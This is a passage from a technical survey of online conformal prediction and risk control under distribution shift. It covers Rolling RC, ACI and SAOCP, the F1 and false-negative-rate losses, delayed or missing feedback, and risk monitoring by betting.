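The coverage of 80.00% and the mean length of 18.04 metres come from a single run of this set-up. In the preprint, the researchers chose γ = 0.2 because it gave the narrowest intervals among the candidates with more than 79.9% coverage on images 7,001 to 8,000.

Two details affect how to interpret the 18.04 metres. Networks of this kind estimate depth only up to an unknown scale and shift, so the researchers gave the method the true distances of 200 random pixels with every image and used them to convert the output to metres. A camera without these measurements would need another way to set the scale. The recorded distance maps also have gaps, which the researchers filled with an algorithm originally made for colouring images, so some of the "true" distances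 in the coverage figure are themselves estimates.

The researchers then tried three ways for f to measure each pixel's uncertainty: a constant width, a second neural network trained to predict the size of the error, and the average of recent errors. All three reached the target coverage. Averaging recent errors gave the best intervals, while in the preprint the second network did no better than the constant width. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the network needed more training data, and that predicting the error of a depth estimate may be about as hard as predicting the depth.

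Stretching had a different effect here than in the time series. The intervals were narrower without it, but exponential stretching spread the coverage more evenly across pixels and over time. No stretching function is best for every task, and a user can't use the guarantee to choose one.

### Updating old errors with the current model

The ACI variant in the time-series experiments has a weakness common to many online methods. Its list of recent scores contains errors made by earlier versions of the learner. After a shift, the learner may soon fit the new data well, but the large errors from the transition remain in the list and keep the intervals wide.

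Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute the whole list after every round. For each recent data point, they compute what the current model would have predicted if it had trained on only the other recent points, which gives a leave-one-out error. Like the order of steps in Rolling RC, this ensures that no point is judged by a model that has seen its outcome.

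Refitting the model once for every point would be slow, so Jun and Ohn restrict the method to learners with a shortcut. Their main example is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. For such a learner,

leave-one-out error = ordinary error / (1 − w),

where w is the weight of the point's own outcome in its fitted value. With an ordinary error of 0.4 and w = 0.2, the leave-one-out error is 0.5. In a window of 250 points, the shortcut reduced the time per update from about 2,900 milliseconds to 1.4.

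To build an interval for a new input, the method takes the prediction of each leave-one-out model and adds or subtracts the matching error. The ends of the interval are quantiles of these sums and differences, and ACI's feedback rule sets the quantile level. That rule responds only to hits and misses, so its guarantee carries over however often the errors in the list change. (The main text of the paper swaps the two safeguards and outputs the empty set where it should output the whole line. Followed literally, this would trap the method in endless misses. The proof in the appendix has them the right way round.)

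Jun and Ohn tested the method on simulated data with ten inputs and a linear relation that changes abruptly after round 250 of 1,000. They compared it with four learners whose past errors stay fixed: kernel ridge regression, AMRules (a set of local linear models), AMF (a forest of random trees) and FIMT-DD (a tree with linear models in its leaves). All five methods used ACI with γ = 0.005 and a target of 90%, and the results are averages over 50 simulations.

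| Base learner | Past errors | Coverage | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | updated | 90.5% | 2.887 |
| AMRules | fixed | 95.8% | 3.856 |
| Kernel ridge regression | fixed | 95.5% | 4.132 |
| AMF | fixed | 92.5% | 5.285 |
| FIMT-DD | fixed | 91.4% | 6.266 |

The four rows with fixed errors differ only in the learner. Their coverage varies by 4.4 percentage points, while the widest intervals are more than 60% wider than the narrowest. FIMT-DD has the widest intervals but the lowest coverage of the four.

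All four overshoot the target, two of them by more than five points. The guarantee allows much larger gaps over so few rounds. With γ = 0.005, even 750 rounds at 95.8% coverage raise the requested miscoverage rate by only about 0.22, so the rule had little time to narrow the intervals.

The overshoot complicates the comparison between the two versions of kernel ridge regression. If the errors are roughly normal, raising coverage from 90.5% to 95.5% requires intervals about 20% wider, but the version with fixed errors has intervals 43% wider. Higher coverage thus accounts for about half of the difference, and the outdated errors for the rest. The comparison is fairer under SAOCP, another update rule in the same experiment, which combines several copies of the feedback rule started at different times. With this rule, the method with updated errors had 91.3% coverage and a mean width of 3.039,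 while AMF had lower coverage, 90.5%, but a larger mean width, 4.928.

The method doesn't apply directly to the LSTM or the depth network, because neither has an exact leave-one-out shortcut. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the window size, which the user has to choose. In the simulations, windows that were too large included outdated observations and widened the intervals, while windows that were too small moved coverage away from the target.

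## Which losses can be controlled: coverage, false negative rate, F1?

Rolling RC can control any bounded loss that is below the target r when the prediction set contains every possible answer and above r when the set is empty. The miss indicator meets both conditions. So does the share of pixels that fall outside their intervals, which is 0 when every interval spans the whole line and 1 when every interval is empty.

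### The false negative rate

When a method tags the objects in a photograph, the true answer is a set of tags, and the method outputs a single list of tags. Feldman and colleagues cover such tasks in an appendix, where they state their theorem for outputs of any kind. The theorem requires a largest output whose loss is below r and a smallest output whose loss is above r, whatever the true answer is. In the tagging task, these outputs are the list of all 80 tags and the empty list.

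The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true tags left out. It is 0 for the full list and 1 for the empty list, so any target strictly between 0 and 1 is allowed. The tagger from the first section outputs every tag that scores at least 1 − θ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the tagger has natural safeguards: it outputs the full list when θ is 1 or more and the empty list when θ is below 0.

The exception is a photograph with no true tags. Its loss is usually set to 0 because there are no tags to miss, so even the empty list has a loss of 0, which is not above r. Only the upper half of the guarantee then holds. θ still can't rise far above 1, so the average loss exceeds r by at most a constant divided by T. But θ can now fall without limit, and the average loss can stay below r forever.

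An average loss below r is harmless in itself, but the accompanying fall in θ can cause failures later. Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled the false negative rate (FNR), the share of polyp pixels that a segmentation model missed in images of the gut. They calibrated on 1,000 images, and the FNR averaged 0.0987 against a target of 0.1. Suppose a hospital runs an online version on colonoscopy video, where long stretches show no polyp. With γ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, each empty frame has zero loss and lowers θ by 0.005, so 10,000 of them lower it by 50. When a polyp appears, θ needs about 1,100 frames to recover, and until then the method marks no pixels. The average loss is still on target, because the 10,000 empty frames offset the 1,100 failures.

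A simple remedy is to leave θ unchanged in rounds with no true tag. The theorem then applies to the remaining rounds, and the average over those rounds approaches r.

An FNR of 10% can mean that every photograph lacks a tenth of its tags, or that one photograph in ten lacks all of them. A user who wants to prevent large failures can define the loss as 1 if more than, say, a fifth of the true tags are missing and 0 otherwise. This loss also passes the test, and its average is the share of photographs with a large failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same construction works for calibration on exchangeable data.

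Some losses need an artificial empty output to get both halves of the guarantee. In another of their experiments, a classifier could name a broad group, such as "dog", instead of a breed. The loss measured how far the true class lay from the chosen group in a hierarchy with 14 levels, and it averaged 0.0499 against a target of 0.05. The smallest output here is a single class, and if that class is right, the loss is 0. An online version would therefore have only the upper half of the guarantee, unless the user added an empty output with a loss of 1. Few users would want to add one, since the upper half is what protects them.

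### Why F1 fails for a list of labels

F1 is a common score for lists of labels because it penalises both missing labels and wrong ones. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed labels that are true) and recall (the share of true labels that are listed), which works out as

F1 = 2 × (true labels in the list) / (length of the list + number of true labels).

A higher F1 is better, so the loss is 1 − F1. Suppose a photograph has three true labels out of 80 possible ones, and the tagger ranks them first, second and fourth.

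| Length of list | True labels in it | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The loss falls, rises, falls and rises again as the list grows. The proof for Rolling RC doesn't need a monotone loss, but the theorem still doesn't apply with a target of r = 0.3, because the full list (last row) has a loss far above r.

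If every photograph looks like this one and θ starts at a value that gives a list of three or four labels, the rule alternates between the two lengths and the average loss settles at 0.3. But if the list ever has six labels, its loss is above the target, so the rule raises θ, which makes the list longer and the loss worse. This repeats until the method outputs all 80 labels in every round, with a loss of 0.93. A few difficult photographs could be enough to push the list to six labels.

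A different safeguard would not help. The general theorem lets the user choose any output for θ above M, as long as its loss is below r for every possible truth. If a photograph may have just one true label, any list that omits a label could have a loss of 1. Only the full list remains, and its loss for a photograph with one true label is 1 − 2/81, or about 0.975.

No other method can succeed on every sequence either. Suppose each photograph has one true label, drawn at random from the 80, and the image gives no information about which. A list of k labels includes the true one with probability k/80, and its F1 is then 2/(k + 1). The expected F1 is therefore 2k/(80(k + 1)), which is never more than about 0.025. The method can still control the FNR on this stream, because it can list all 80 labels.

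### A version of F1 that works

In question answering, the prediction set can hold several candidate answers, each with its own F1. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the loss as 1 minus the best F1 among them. They treat each answer as a bag of words, ignoring punctuation and articles, and compare it with every reference answer. For example, if a reference answer is "Honolulu, Hawaii" and a candidate is "Honolulu", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. (The paper describes F1 as a geometric average of precision and recall, but the standard definition is the harmonic mean.)

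Adding a candidate can't lower the best F1, so this loss never rises as the set grows. The set of all possible answers contains a correct one, so its loss is 0. If we count the best F1 of an empty set as 0, its loss is 1. Both requirements then hold for every target strictly between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested conformal risk control with this loss on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Their model extracted several hundred candidate answers per question from the 100 most relevant passages. They calibrated on 2,500 questions and tested on 1,110, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The loss averaged 0.2996 against a target of 0.3. They chose that target because answers at that level were usually nearly correct. Farinhas and colleagues later used the same loss with weighted calibration data, giving larger weights to past questions similar to the new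 one.

A few hundred extracted candidates may not include a good answer, so even the largest real output could have a loss above r. Above M, an online version would also have to output "any answer is possible", which is useless to the reader but keeps the guarantee.

This loss also lacks part of F1's appeal, because it accounts for precision within each candidate but not across the set. A set with one perfect answer and 50 wrong ones has a loss of 0, so a user has to check the size of the sets as well.

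Feldman and colleagues name the FNR and F1 in their abstract as risks that Rolling RC can control, but their preprint contains no experiment with either, even in the appendices. The experiments control coverage, a counter of consecutive misses, and losses on depth images. The theorem covers the FNR and the best-candidate form of F1, but the evidence that these losses work well comes from batch calibration.

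### Average of rates or pooled rate?

Rolling RC with the false negative rate (FNR) as its loss controls the average of the photographs' individual FNRs. This average can differ from the pooled rate, which is the total number of missed labels divided by the total number of true labels. Suppose the tagger misses the only true label of one photograph and finds all nine true labels of another. The average FNR is 50%, while the pooled rate is 10%.

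The appropriate rate depends on the application. In the polyp task, averaging over images gives a small polyp as much weight as a large one. A method could meet a target for the pooled pixel rate while missing every small polyp. If a tagger's labels are used in a search index, each missed label may matter equally, which would make the pooled rate the natural choice.

The pooled rate is a ratio of two sums, so it isn't the average of any per-round rate. It can still be controlled with a different loss. The following derivation does not come from Feldman and colleagues or the other works cited here, but it needs only the two steps of their proof. Let nₜ be the number of true labels in round t and missedₜ the number of them left out. Take the loss

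lₜ = missedₜ − r × nₜ, with a target of 0.

The update becomes θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(missedₜ − r × nₜ). Each missed label raises θ by γ(1 − r), and each label found lowers it by γr, as if every true label were its own round of ACI.

If a round has true labels, the full list has a loss of −r × nₜ, which is below 0, and the empty list has a loss of (1 − r) × nₜ, which is above 0. If it has none, the loss is 0 and θ doesn't move, so the long downward drift from the colonoscopy example can't occur. As long as the number of labels per round has an upper limit, θ stays bounded. Adding up the updates and dividing by γ times the total number of true labels gives

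pooled FNR − r = (θ_end − θ₁) / (γ × total number of true labels).

For example, suppose each photograph has at most 20 true labels, γ is 0.01, r is 0.1, and θ starts at 0.5. θ then stays between −0.02 and 1.18, so the gap between the pooled FNR and r is at most 68 divided by the number of true labels so far. After 6,800 true labels, the pooled FNR must be within one percentage point of 10%. The bound tightens with the number of true labels rather than the number of rounds, so it is weak on a stream where true labels are rare.

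Pooling does not make F1 controllable. For a target of 0.3, the corresponding loss is 0.7 × (length of the list + number of true labels) − 2 × (true labels in the list). This loss would have to be negative for the full list, but in the example above it is 0.7 × 83 − 6 = 52.1.

### A loss that depends on the past

A coverage rate of 90% can come from isolated misses or from long runs of them. To distinguish these cases, Feldman and colleagues introduced the miscoverage counter (MC), which goes up by 1 after every miss and returns to 0 after a hit. Three isolated misses add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the sum of its values, while three in a row add 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The counter's average can be controlled like any other risk, even though the loss in one round now depends on earlier rounds, because the proof uses only the sequence of losses.

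The target is based on an ideal model whose intervals miss with probability α in every round, independently of the past. For this model, the chance that the counter is at least k is αᵏ. Summing over k ≥ 1 gives an average count of α/(1 − α), which is 1/9 for α = 0.1.

The counter is never smaller than the miss indicator, so holding its average at 1/9 also keeps the miscoverage rate at or below 1/9, and coverage at or above 88.9%. If the misses come in runs, coverage has to be higher, which requires wider intervals. A run of three, for instance, adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the counter's sum, so an average of 1/9 allows one such run every 54 rounds, or a miscoverage rate of 5.6%.

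On the five time series, the counter averaged more than 1/9 when Rolling RC controlled only coverage, so the misses clustered. When Rolling RC used the counter as the loss, with r set to 1/9, the counter's average met the target and coverage was also valid.

The theorem requires a bounded loss, but the counter in this experiment has no upper limit. Feldman and colleagues suggest capping it at some large number. They left it uncapped in their experiments because they saw that it did not get very high.

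The safeguards make the cap unnecessary. The kth miss in a row raises θ by γ(k − r), so θ climbs faster with every miss. Once θ exceeds M, the method outputs the whole line, which is a hit, and the counter returns to 0. A run also can't start with θ very low, because an empty set counts as a miss and pushes θ back up. In the half-width example with m = 0, M = 10 and γ = 0.5, no run can be longer than 6 misses, compared with 23 under the ordinary coverage rule. The losses that occur are therefore bounded, which is enough for the proof. But with safeguards at ±9,999 and γ = 0.05, the limit is about 900 misses in a row, so the worst case is much less reassuring.

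The faster climb also causes overshoot. If θ is 1 when the forecast error jumps to 4, the counter rule with γ = 0.5 takes four misses to raise θ above 4, compared with seven for the coverage rule. But θ reaches 5.8, and the intervals stay wider than necessary for more than 30 rounds.

### Non-monotone losses in batch calibration

Unlike Rolling RC, conformal risk control needs a monotone loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss is not monotone, its expected value can be arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) explains when this happens.

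Suppose a parameter has 100 ordinary settings, each with a loss that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other settings. A final setting always has a loss of 0. With 19 calibration points and a target of 0.1, the method picks the first setting whose loss is 1 on at most one calibration point. Each ordinary setting has an 8.3% chance of passing this test, so at least one of the 100 almost certainly passes by luck. The expected loss is then 0.2, twice the target. This problem would go away with more data and get worse with more settings.

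One remedy is to replace the loss of each set with the largest loss of any set at least as large. This restores monotonicity and the guarantee, but it helps only if the original loss is nearly monotone. With the F1 loss for a label list, every set would be assigned the full list's loss of 0.93.

Aldirawi and colleagues instead leave the loss unchanged and bound how far its expected value can exceed the target. They assume independent draws from one distribution, a bounded loss, a finite number m of settings, and a last setting whose expected loss is at most the target. The excess is then at most of order √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration points. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 100 settings, it is at most 0.056 with 1,000 points and 0.018 with 10,000. They also prove that this selection rule can't have a better rate in general. To keep the expected loss within the original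 target, a user can subtract this bound from the target beforehand, provided the last setting meets the stricter target too.

In the experiment on COCO photographs, the loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for more than three detections. The target was 0.33. The standard method's loss exceeded it in about 48% of random splits and the corrected method's in about 1%, but the corrected method made 8.7 detections per photograph instead of 5.1. A rate near 48% is expected for the standard method, because its guarantee concerns the expected loss and its mean loss was close to the target. The corrected method's guarantee did not apply here, because with 200 settings and 2,500 calibration points the correction lowers the target to about 0.29, and the measured loss at the last setting was about 0.32.

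*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead relies on stability. If adding or removing one data point changes the loss only slightly on average, the expected loss on new data exceeds the target by at most that change. For monotone losses the change is zero, which recovers the original result. The paper also controls the error rate among the predictions a classifier makes when it can abstain. It replaces this ratio with an ordinary loss, the number of errors minus the target times the number of predictions, as in the pooled FNR above.

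The corrections in Angelopoulos's experiments were small. When he controlled the share of marked pixels that were not polyp, the estimated correction was 0.00007 with 500 calibration images. For the classifier that can abstain, it was 0.006 with 1,000 images. He estimated these values by resampling the calibration data, but he has not proved that the estimates are reliable.

Neither result carries over to adversarial sequences, because both rely on calibration data that resemble future data. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their result to distribution shift, but the extension requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities to be known and bounded. Angelopoulos leaves non-exchangeable data to future work.

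Some losses don't need this extension. Rolling RC can control the loss in the 100-settings example on any sequence if the user chooses the safe setting when θ is above M and an empty output, with a loss of 1, when θ is below m. Because the ordinary settings have an average loss of 0.2, θ drifts up to the safe setting and back, and the average loss settles at 0.1. However, the method uses the safe setting in about half the rounds.

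The F1 of a label list differs because it has no safe output. With independent draws from one distribution, a user can still set a target of 0.3 by restricting the settings to short lists, as long as the last setting has an expected loss of at most 0.3. On an arbitrary sequence, no such target is possible, as the example of photographs with random labels shows.

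## What can go wrong while the long-run average is correct?

A method can meet the long-run guarantee without using the data, so a correct long-run average is no evidence that the prediction sets are useful. Suppose a method repeatedly outputs the set of all possible answers for nine rounds and then the empty set for one. Its miscoverage rate converges to 10% on every sequence, and after T rounds it is within 0.9/T of that target, compared with ACI's bound of 181/T for γ = 0.005. The same scheme brings the false negative rate to 10%.

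*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rules out such schemes with a second measure, regret. Each round's loss compares the method's half-width with the smallest one that would have covered the true answer. For a 90% target, this is again the pinball loss, which is 0.1 per unit of excess half-width and 0.9 per unit of shortfall. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed half-width in hindsight.

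For example, suppose the forecast is always off by 1, the full set counts as a half-width of 10, and the empty set counts as 0. The trivial scheme has a loss of 0.9 in every round, both in the nine rounds out of ten when it is 9 units too wide and in the one when it is 1 unit too narrow. A fixed half-width of 1 has no loss, so the trivial scheme's regret grows by 0.9 per round. Under Rolling RC with γ = 0.5, the half-width cycles between 0.95 and 1.40, and the average loss is about 0.02 per round. With a step size suited to the run length T, Rolling RC's total regret grows only like √T.

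Low regret alone isn't enough either. On the same stream, a fixed half-width of 1 − 1/√T has a total regret of only 0.9√T but misses every time. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that neither property implies the other without further assumptions, so each method needs a separate proof of each property.

### Runs of misses after a shift

In the worked example, the shift caused seven misses in a row with a step size of γ = 0.5 and 47 in a row with γ = 0.05, although the long-run rate was 10% in both cases. The best step size depends on how fast the data will change, which the user rarely knows in advance. Stretching functions are one partial remedy, and running several step sizes at once is another.

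In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. Each copy produces its own miscoverage rate. After each round, the method finds the highest rate whose prediction set would still have covered the true outcome, and computes the pinball loss for each copy's distance from that rate. It then multiplies the copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive constant, and uses the weighted average of the eight rates for the next prediction set.

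To respond faster after a shift, the method also takes a small fraction σ of the total weight in every round and divides it equally among the copies. Suppose that the copy with a large step has a loss 0.002 higher per round than one with a small step in calm data, and 0.07 lower after a shift. After 5,000 calm rounds, its total loss is 10 higher, and without this redistribution it would need about 143 rounds to catch up. The recommended settings give η ≈ 2.8 and σ = 0.001, so no copy's share of the weight falls below 1/8,000. Starting from that minimum share, the copy with the large step catches up in about 47 rounds.

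For every interval of a length chosen in advance, such as 500 rounds, the guarantee bounds how far the average loss can exceed that of any comparison sequence of requests. The bound depends on the interval's length and on how much the comparison sequence moves. The theorem needs a largest step size slightly above 1, while the largest in the experiments was 0.128. If we extend the list of step sizes to 1.024 and assume no shift, the bound on the excess over 500 rounds is about 0.75 per round. Always requesting 10% would give an average loss of 0.045 per round on such data, so the bound is too loose to be useful at this length. Drawing conclusions about local coverage from it also requires assumptions about the data's distribution.

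Simulations are therefore the better evidence. Gibbs and Candès generated normal outcomes whose mean switched between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then between the small values again. They compared their method with AgACI, a 2022 method by Zaffran and colleagues that gives old and recent performance similar weight. AgACI was slow to raise its step size in the second phase and never lowered it in the third. On data without shifts, AgACI did slightly better.

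With constant η and σ, the long-run miscoverage rate can settle slightly away from its target. Gibbs and Candès prove that this bias disappears if η and σ both shrink to zero, but old data then dominate the weights and the method adapts more slowly. They prefer constant values because the bias was too small to matter in their examples.

### Low regret on every interval

Bhatnagar and colleagues consider a stream where the required half-width is 1 in the first half and 100 in the second. The best fixed half-width for the whole run is 100, so a method that always uses 100 has no regret overall, although its prediction intervals are 100 times too wide for half the run. Strongly adaptive regret avoids this by comparing the method with the best fixed half-width on each time interval separately, so the user does not need to know which interval length matters. The bound has to depend on the interval's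 length because, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains, a single bound for all lengths would be of order √T at best, which is meaningless for a time interval of √T rounds or fewer.

SAOCP starts a new copy of the feedback rule in every round, with a lifetime proportional to the largest power of 2 that divides the round number. A copy started in round 64 therefore lasts 64 times as long as one started in round 65. The number of copies active in round t is only about a constant times log₂ t. Each copy takes large steps at first and smaller ones as feedback accumulates. SAOCP averages the copies' half-widths, with weights based on their recent losses. After a shift, there is always a recently started copy that has used only the new data.

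If D is the largest half-width ever needed in a run of T rounds, the regret on every interval of any length k is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), whatever the sequence. No method can improve on the order D√k, but the constant is large. When T = 10,000, the bound is below the highest possible total loss only for intervals longer than about 2,800 rounds.

This bound limits regret, not the number of misses. Without assumptions, a single copy's long-run coverage is proven to approach the target at a rate of order (log T)/T^(1/4), much slower than 1/T. The corresponding result for SAOCP applies to a randomised version and depends on how smoothly the weights change. Coverage on every interval requires assumptions about the distribution.

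Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the method on 4,227 daily time series, with 120 test rounds each. The table gives the results for Prophet, a forecasting model that predicts values from the date alone. "Worst local gap" is the largest difference between the miscoverage rate and 10% over any 20 consecutive rounds, averaged across all the series.

| Method | Coverage | Median width | Worst local gap |
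|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past errors | 59.9% | 0.349 | 0.614 |
| Several step sizes, quantile scale | 76.7% | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| Several step sizes, half-width scale | 86.6% | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | 0.172 |

The second and third rows use an earlier version of Gibbs and Candès's method. They differ only in whether the copies adjust a position in the list of past errors or the half-width itself, and this change accounts for more of the improvement than SAOCP does. Even a perfect method would have a positive gap here. If misses were independent with a 10% chance, about one 20-round window in 23 would contain at least five. The trivial scheme has a gap of zero because any 20 consecutive rounds include two empty sets, so local coverage means little unless the widths are also reasonable.

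### When one group pays for another

Suppose 80% of a stream's images come from a hospital with good equipment and 20% from one with older equipment. If the method misses 5% of the time at the first hospital and 30% at the second, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which is the target. Patients at the second hospital have six times the risk of a miss, and this can continue indefinitely because the average is on target.

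If the groups don't overlap and are known in advance, the user can run a separate θ for each. The theorem then holds within each group, but it counts only that group's rounds, so a group that makes up 1% of the stream takes 100 times as long to reach a given bound. Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, avoid fixed groups and replace the single threshold with a function of the input, θ(x) = f(x) + c. The number c follows the ordinary update rule, while f changes according to

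f(x) ← (1 − λγ) × f(x) + γ(lₜ − r) × k(Xₜ, x).

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. It equals κ for identical inputs and falls towards zero as inputs become less similar. The shrinkage rate λ makes old corrections fade. With γ = 0.1, κ = 1 and r = 0.1, an image with a loss of 0.6 raises c by 0.05. It also raises f by another 0.05 at that image, by less at similar images, and by almost nothing at very different ones.

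Zecchin and Simeone tested the method on tumour segmentation, using images from five public collections. They set aside 50 images per collection and used the remaining 2,098 as the stream, with a target FNR of 10%. All methods reached the target on the stream. On the held-out images, however, the single threshold's FNR ranged from 8% for one collection (CVC-300) to 32% for another (ETIS-LaribPolypDB), and the overall average was above 10%. The localized method brought the collections' FNRs closer together and the average closer to the target, mainly by marking larger areas in the most difficult collection. The paper shows these improvements only in a plot.

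For independent draws from one distribution, Zecchin and Simeone bound the average loss when some regions of the input space get more weight than others. The bound is looser for narrower regions. No method can guarantee the target separately for every possible input without making strong assumptions or producing uninformative sets.

For arbitrary sequences, the paper bounds the gap between the average loss and r by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a constant equal to κ times the largest possible loss. With κ = 1, as in the experiments, and losses up to 1, the constant is 1 and the bound holds trivially. The abstract nevertheless describes the method as preserving the worst-case guarantee.

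The constant seems to come from the proof, not the method. The following argument is not in the paper, but it needs only the two steps of the Rolling RC proof and a fixed γ. For losses between 0 and 1, each update shrinks f by a fraction λγ and then changes it by at most γκ, so f stays between −κ/λ and κ/λ. If c is more than κ/λ above the largest possible score, the method outputs the full set and c falls. If c is below −κ/λ, the set is empty and c rises. So c is bounded. Because c follows the ordinary rule, the gap is (c_end − c₁)/(γT), which therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, for any κ. This helps little in practice, because the experiments used λ = 0.0001, which makes κ/λ 10,000. With γ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only after about 10 million rounds.

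The method must also store every past input, so its memory use grows with the length of the stream. Zecchin and Simeone offer a version that uses less memory but is less well localized.

### Coverage at every threshold level

In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues raised the related objection that ACI's requests might swing between far too high and far too low, so that it reaches the target only because the errors cancel, much as in the trivial scheme. Their alternative, multivalid prediction, requires the miscoverage rate to approach 10% separately among the rounds that used each threshold. The trivial scheme fails this test because it misses in 0% of rounds with the full set and 100% of rounds with the empty set. Multivalid prediction also requires the right coverage within groups chosen by the user.

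As Gibbs and Candès describe it, the method keeps a grid of possible thresholds and picks the one with the best coverage record so far. This works well if one threshold is right for the whole stream, but in their simulations the method hardly adapted to drifts or jumps, because a long record changes slowly. The requirement also splits the data by group and threshold. Ten non-overlapping groups and 40 thresholds make 400 combinations, so 10,000 rounds provide an average of only 25 per combination. With 25 rounds, one extra miss changes the miss rate by four percentage points.

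### Reporting only some of the prediction sets

Users often act on only some of the prediction sets. For example, a two-class classifier might report a case only if its set contains a single class, and leave the other cases to a human. Suppose that in 1,000 cases with 10% miscoverage, 600 sets contain both classes. Those sets can't miss, so all 100 misses are among the 400 reported cases, and 25% of the reports are wrong.

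*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) updates the threshold only in the reported rounds. The telescoping sum then runs over those rounds alone, so the share of errors among the reports stays within a bound on any sequence. When the threshold reaches its upper limit, the method must either output the full set or report nothing. The two-class example needs the second option, because the full set never counts as a report there. On a series of electricity prices, the method reported an interval only if the previous price was low. In the plot, the error rate among the reports was close to the 10% target, while ordinary ACI's was far above it.

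Under the second option, reporting stops permanently if the threshold passes its limit, because the threshold can't move without reports. The error guarantee still holds in that case. Humbert and colleagues also find that their guarantee for individual reports has an unavoidable probability of failure when the decision to report depends on the threshold. They assume that the user learns the true answer after each decision.

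### When the true answer arrives late

That assumption is awkward for every feedback method. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* gives the example of a mail-sorting centre where an algorithm reads postal codes. If a person supplied the correct code for every letter, the centre wouldn't need the algorithm. The paper therefore considers "slow teachers", who answer late, and "lazy teachers", who answer only sometimes. Ordinary conformal prediction on exchangeable data remains valid with both kinds of teacher, for instance when the teacher labels every tenth letter.

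For arbitrary sequences and a known maximum delay of d rounds, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, apply the ordinary update whenever a loss arrives. If scores lie between 0 and S and losses between 0 and 1, the gap after T rounds is at most

S/(γT) + (d + 1)/T.

With S = 10, γ = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, a delay of 30 rounds raises the bound from 2.1 to 5.1 percentage points. Even so, the delay can have a severe effect after a shift. Suppose every loss in the worked example arrives 30 rounds late. The forecasts start to fail in round 21, but the losses from the 20 easy rounds arrive in rounds 31 to 50 and lower θ. The method misses 37 times in a row instead of seven. When θ passes 4, the losses from another 30 misses have yet to arrive, and they raise θ to 17.65. With M = 10, the method then outputs the whole line for 169 rounds.

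Another solution is to run several copies of the method in turn, so that each copy receives the loss from its last prediction before it predicts again. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) does this for a method that selects when to request the true answer. In the worked example, 31 copies of Rolling RC would avoid the overshoot, but each copy would adjust to the shift using only its own losses. Each would miss five times, making 155 misses in a row.

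These calculations assume that an old loss is still relevant. The main question in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) is whether late information is still useful for predicting the current round. If conditions change every 20 rounds, a loss from 30 rounds ago always describes conditions that have passed.

### When the true answer never arrives

If an opponent can choose which answers to hide, no method can control the overall average, because all the misses can occur in the hidden rounds. The usual remedy is to choose at random which rounds the user checks. If each round has a 20% chance of a check, the method multiplies the step by 5 in the checked rounds and leaves θ unchanged in the others. With this inverse probability weighting, θ moves on average as if every loss were known. The guarantee then applies to the expected average over the random checks.

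*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online conformal prediction to labels that arrive only with some probability, for systems that learn from an expert who is not always available. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) combines occasional feedback with prior knowledge about the threshold and keeps both long-run coverage and low regret.

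Wang and Simeone study the case where answers are late and the user can follow only K cases at a time, as in a clinic with limited capacity for follow-up visits. Their method randomizes whether to follow each new case and corrects for those it skips. With arbitrary delays, the gap shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), compared with d/T if the user can follow every case. For d = 30 and T = 100,000, ignoring constant factors, these rates give 0.017 with K = 1, 0.0015 with K = 4 and 0.0003 with no limit. If K grows like the logarithm of T/d, the gap shrinks at the unlimited rate. The average includes the rounds whose answers never arrive.

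Feedback can also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose 5% of hits and misses are recorded the wrong way round. Rolling RC then holds the recorded miscoverage rate at 10%, but the true rate is about 5.6%, so the sets are larger than necessary. If more than 10% of the records are wrong, even the full set's recorded miss rate exceeds 10%, and θ grows without limit.

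### Raising an alarm instead

When a model deteriorates, a feedback method enlarges the sets. This keeps the average loss on target, so monitoring that average won't reveal the deterioration. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, keep the sets unchanged and test whether the risk has exceeded its limit.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the expected loss, given the past, is at most r in every round. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake b before each round, based only on past losses. The loss lₜ then multiplies the wealth by 1 + b(lₜ − r). If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20.

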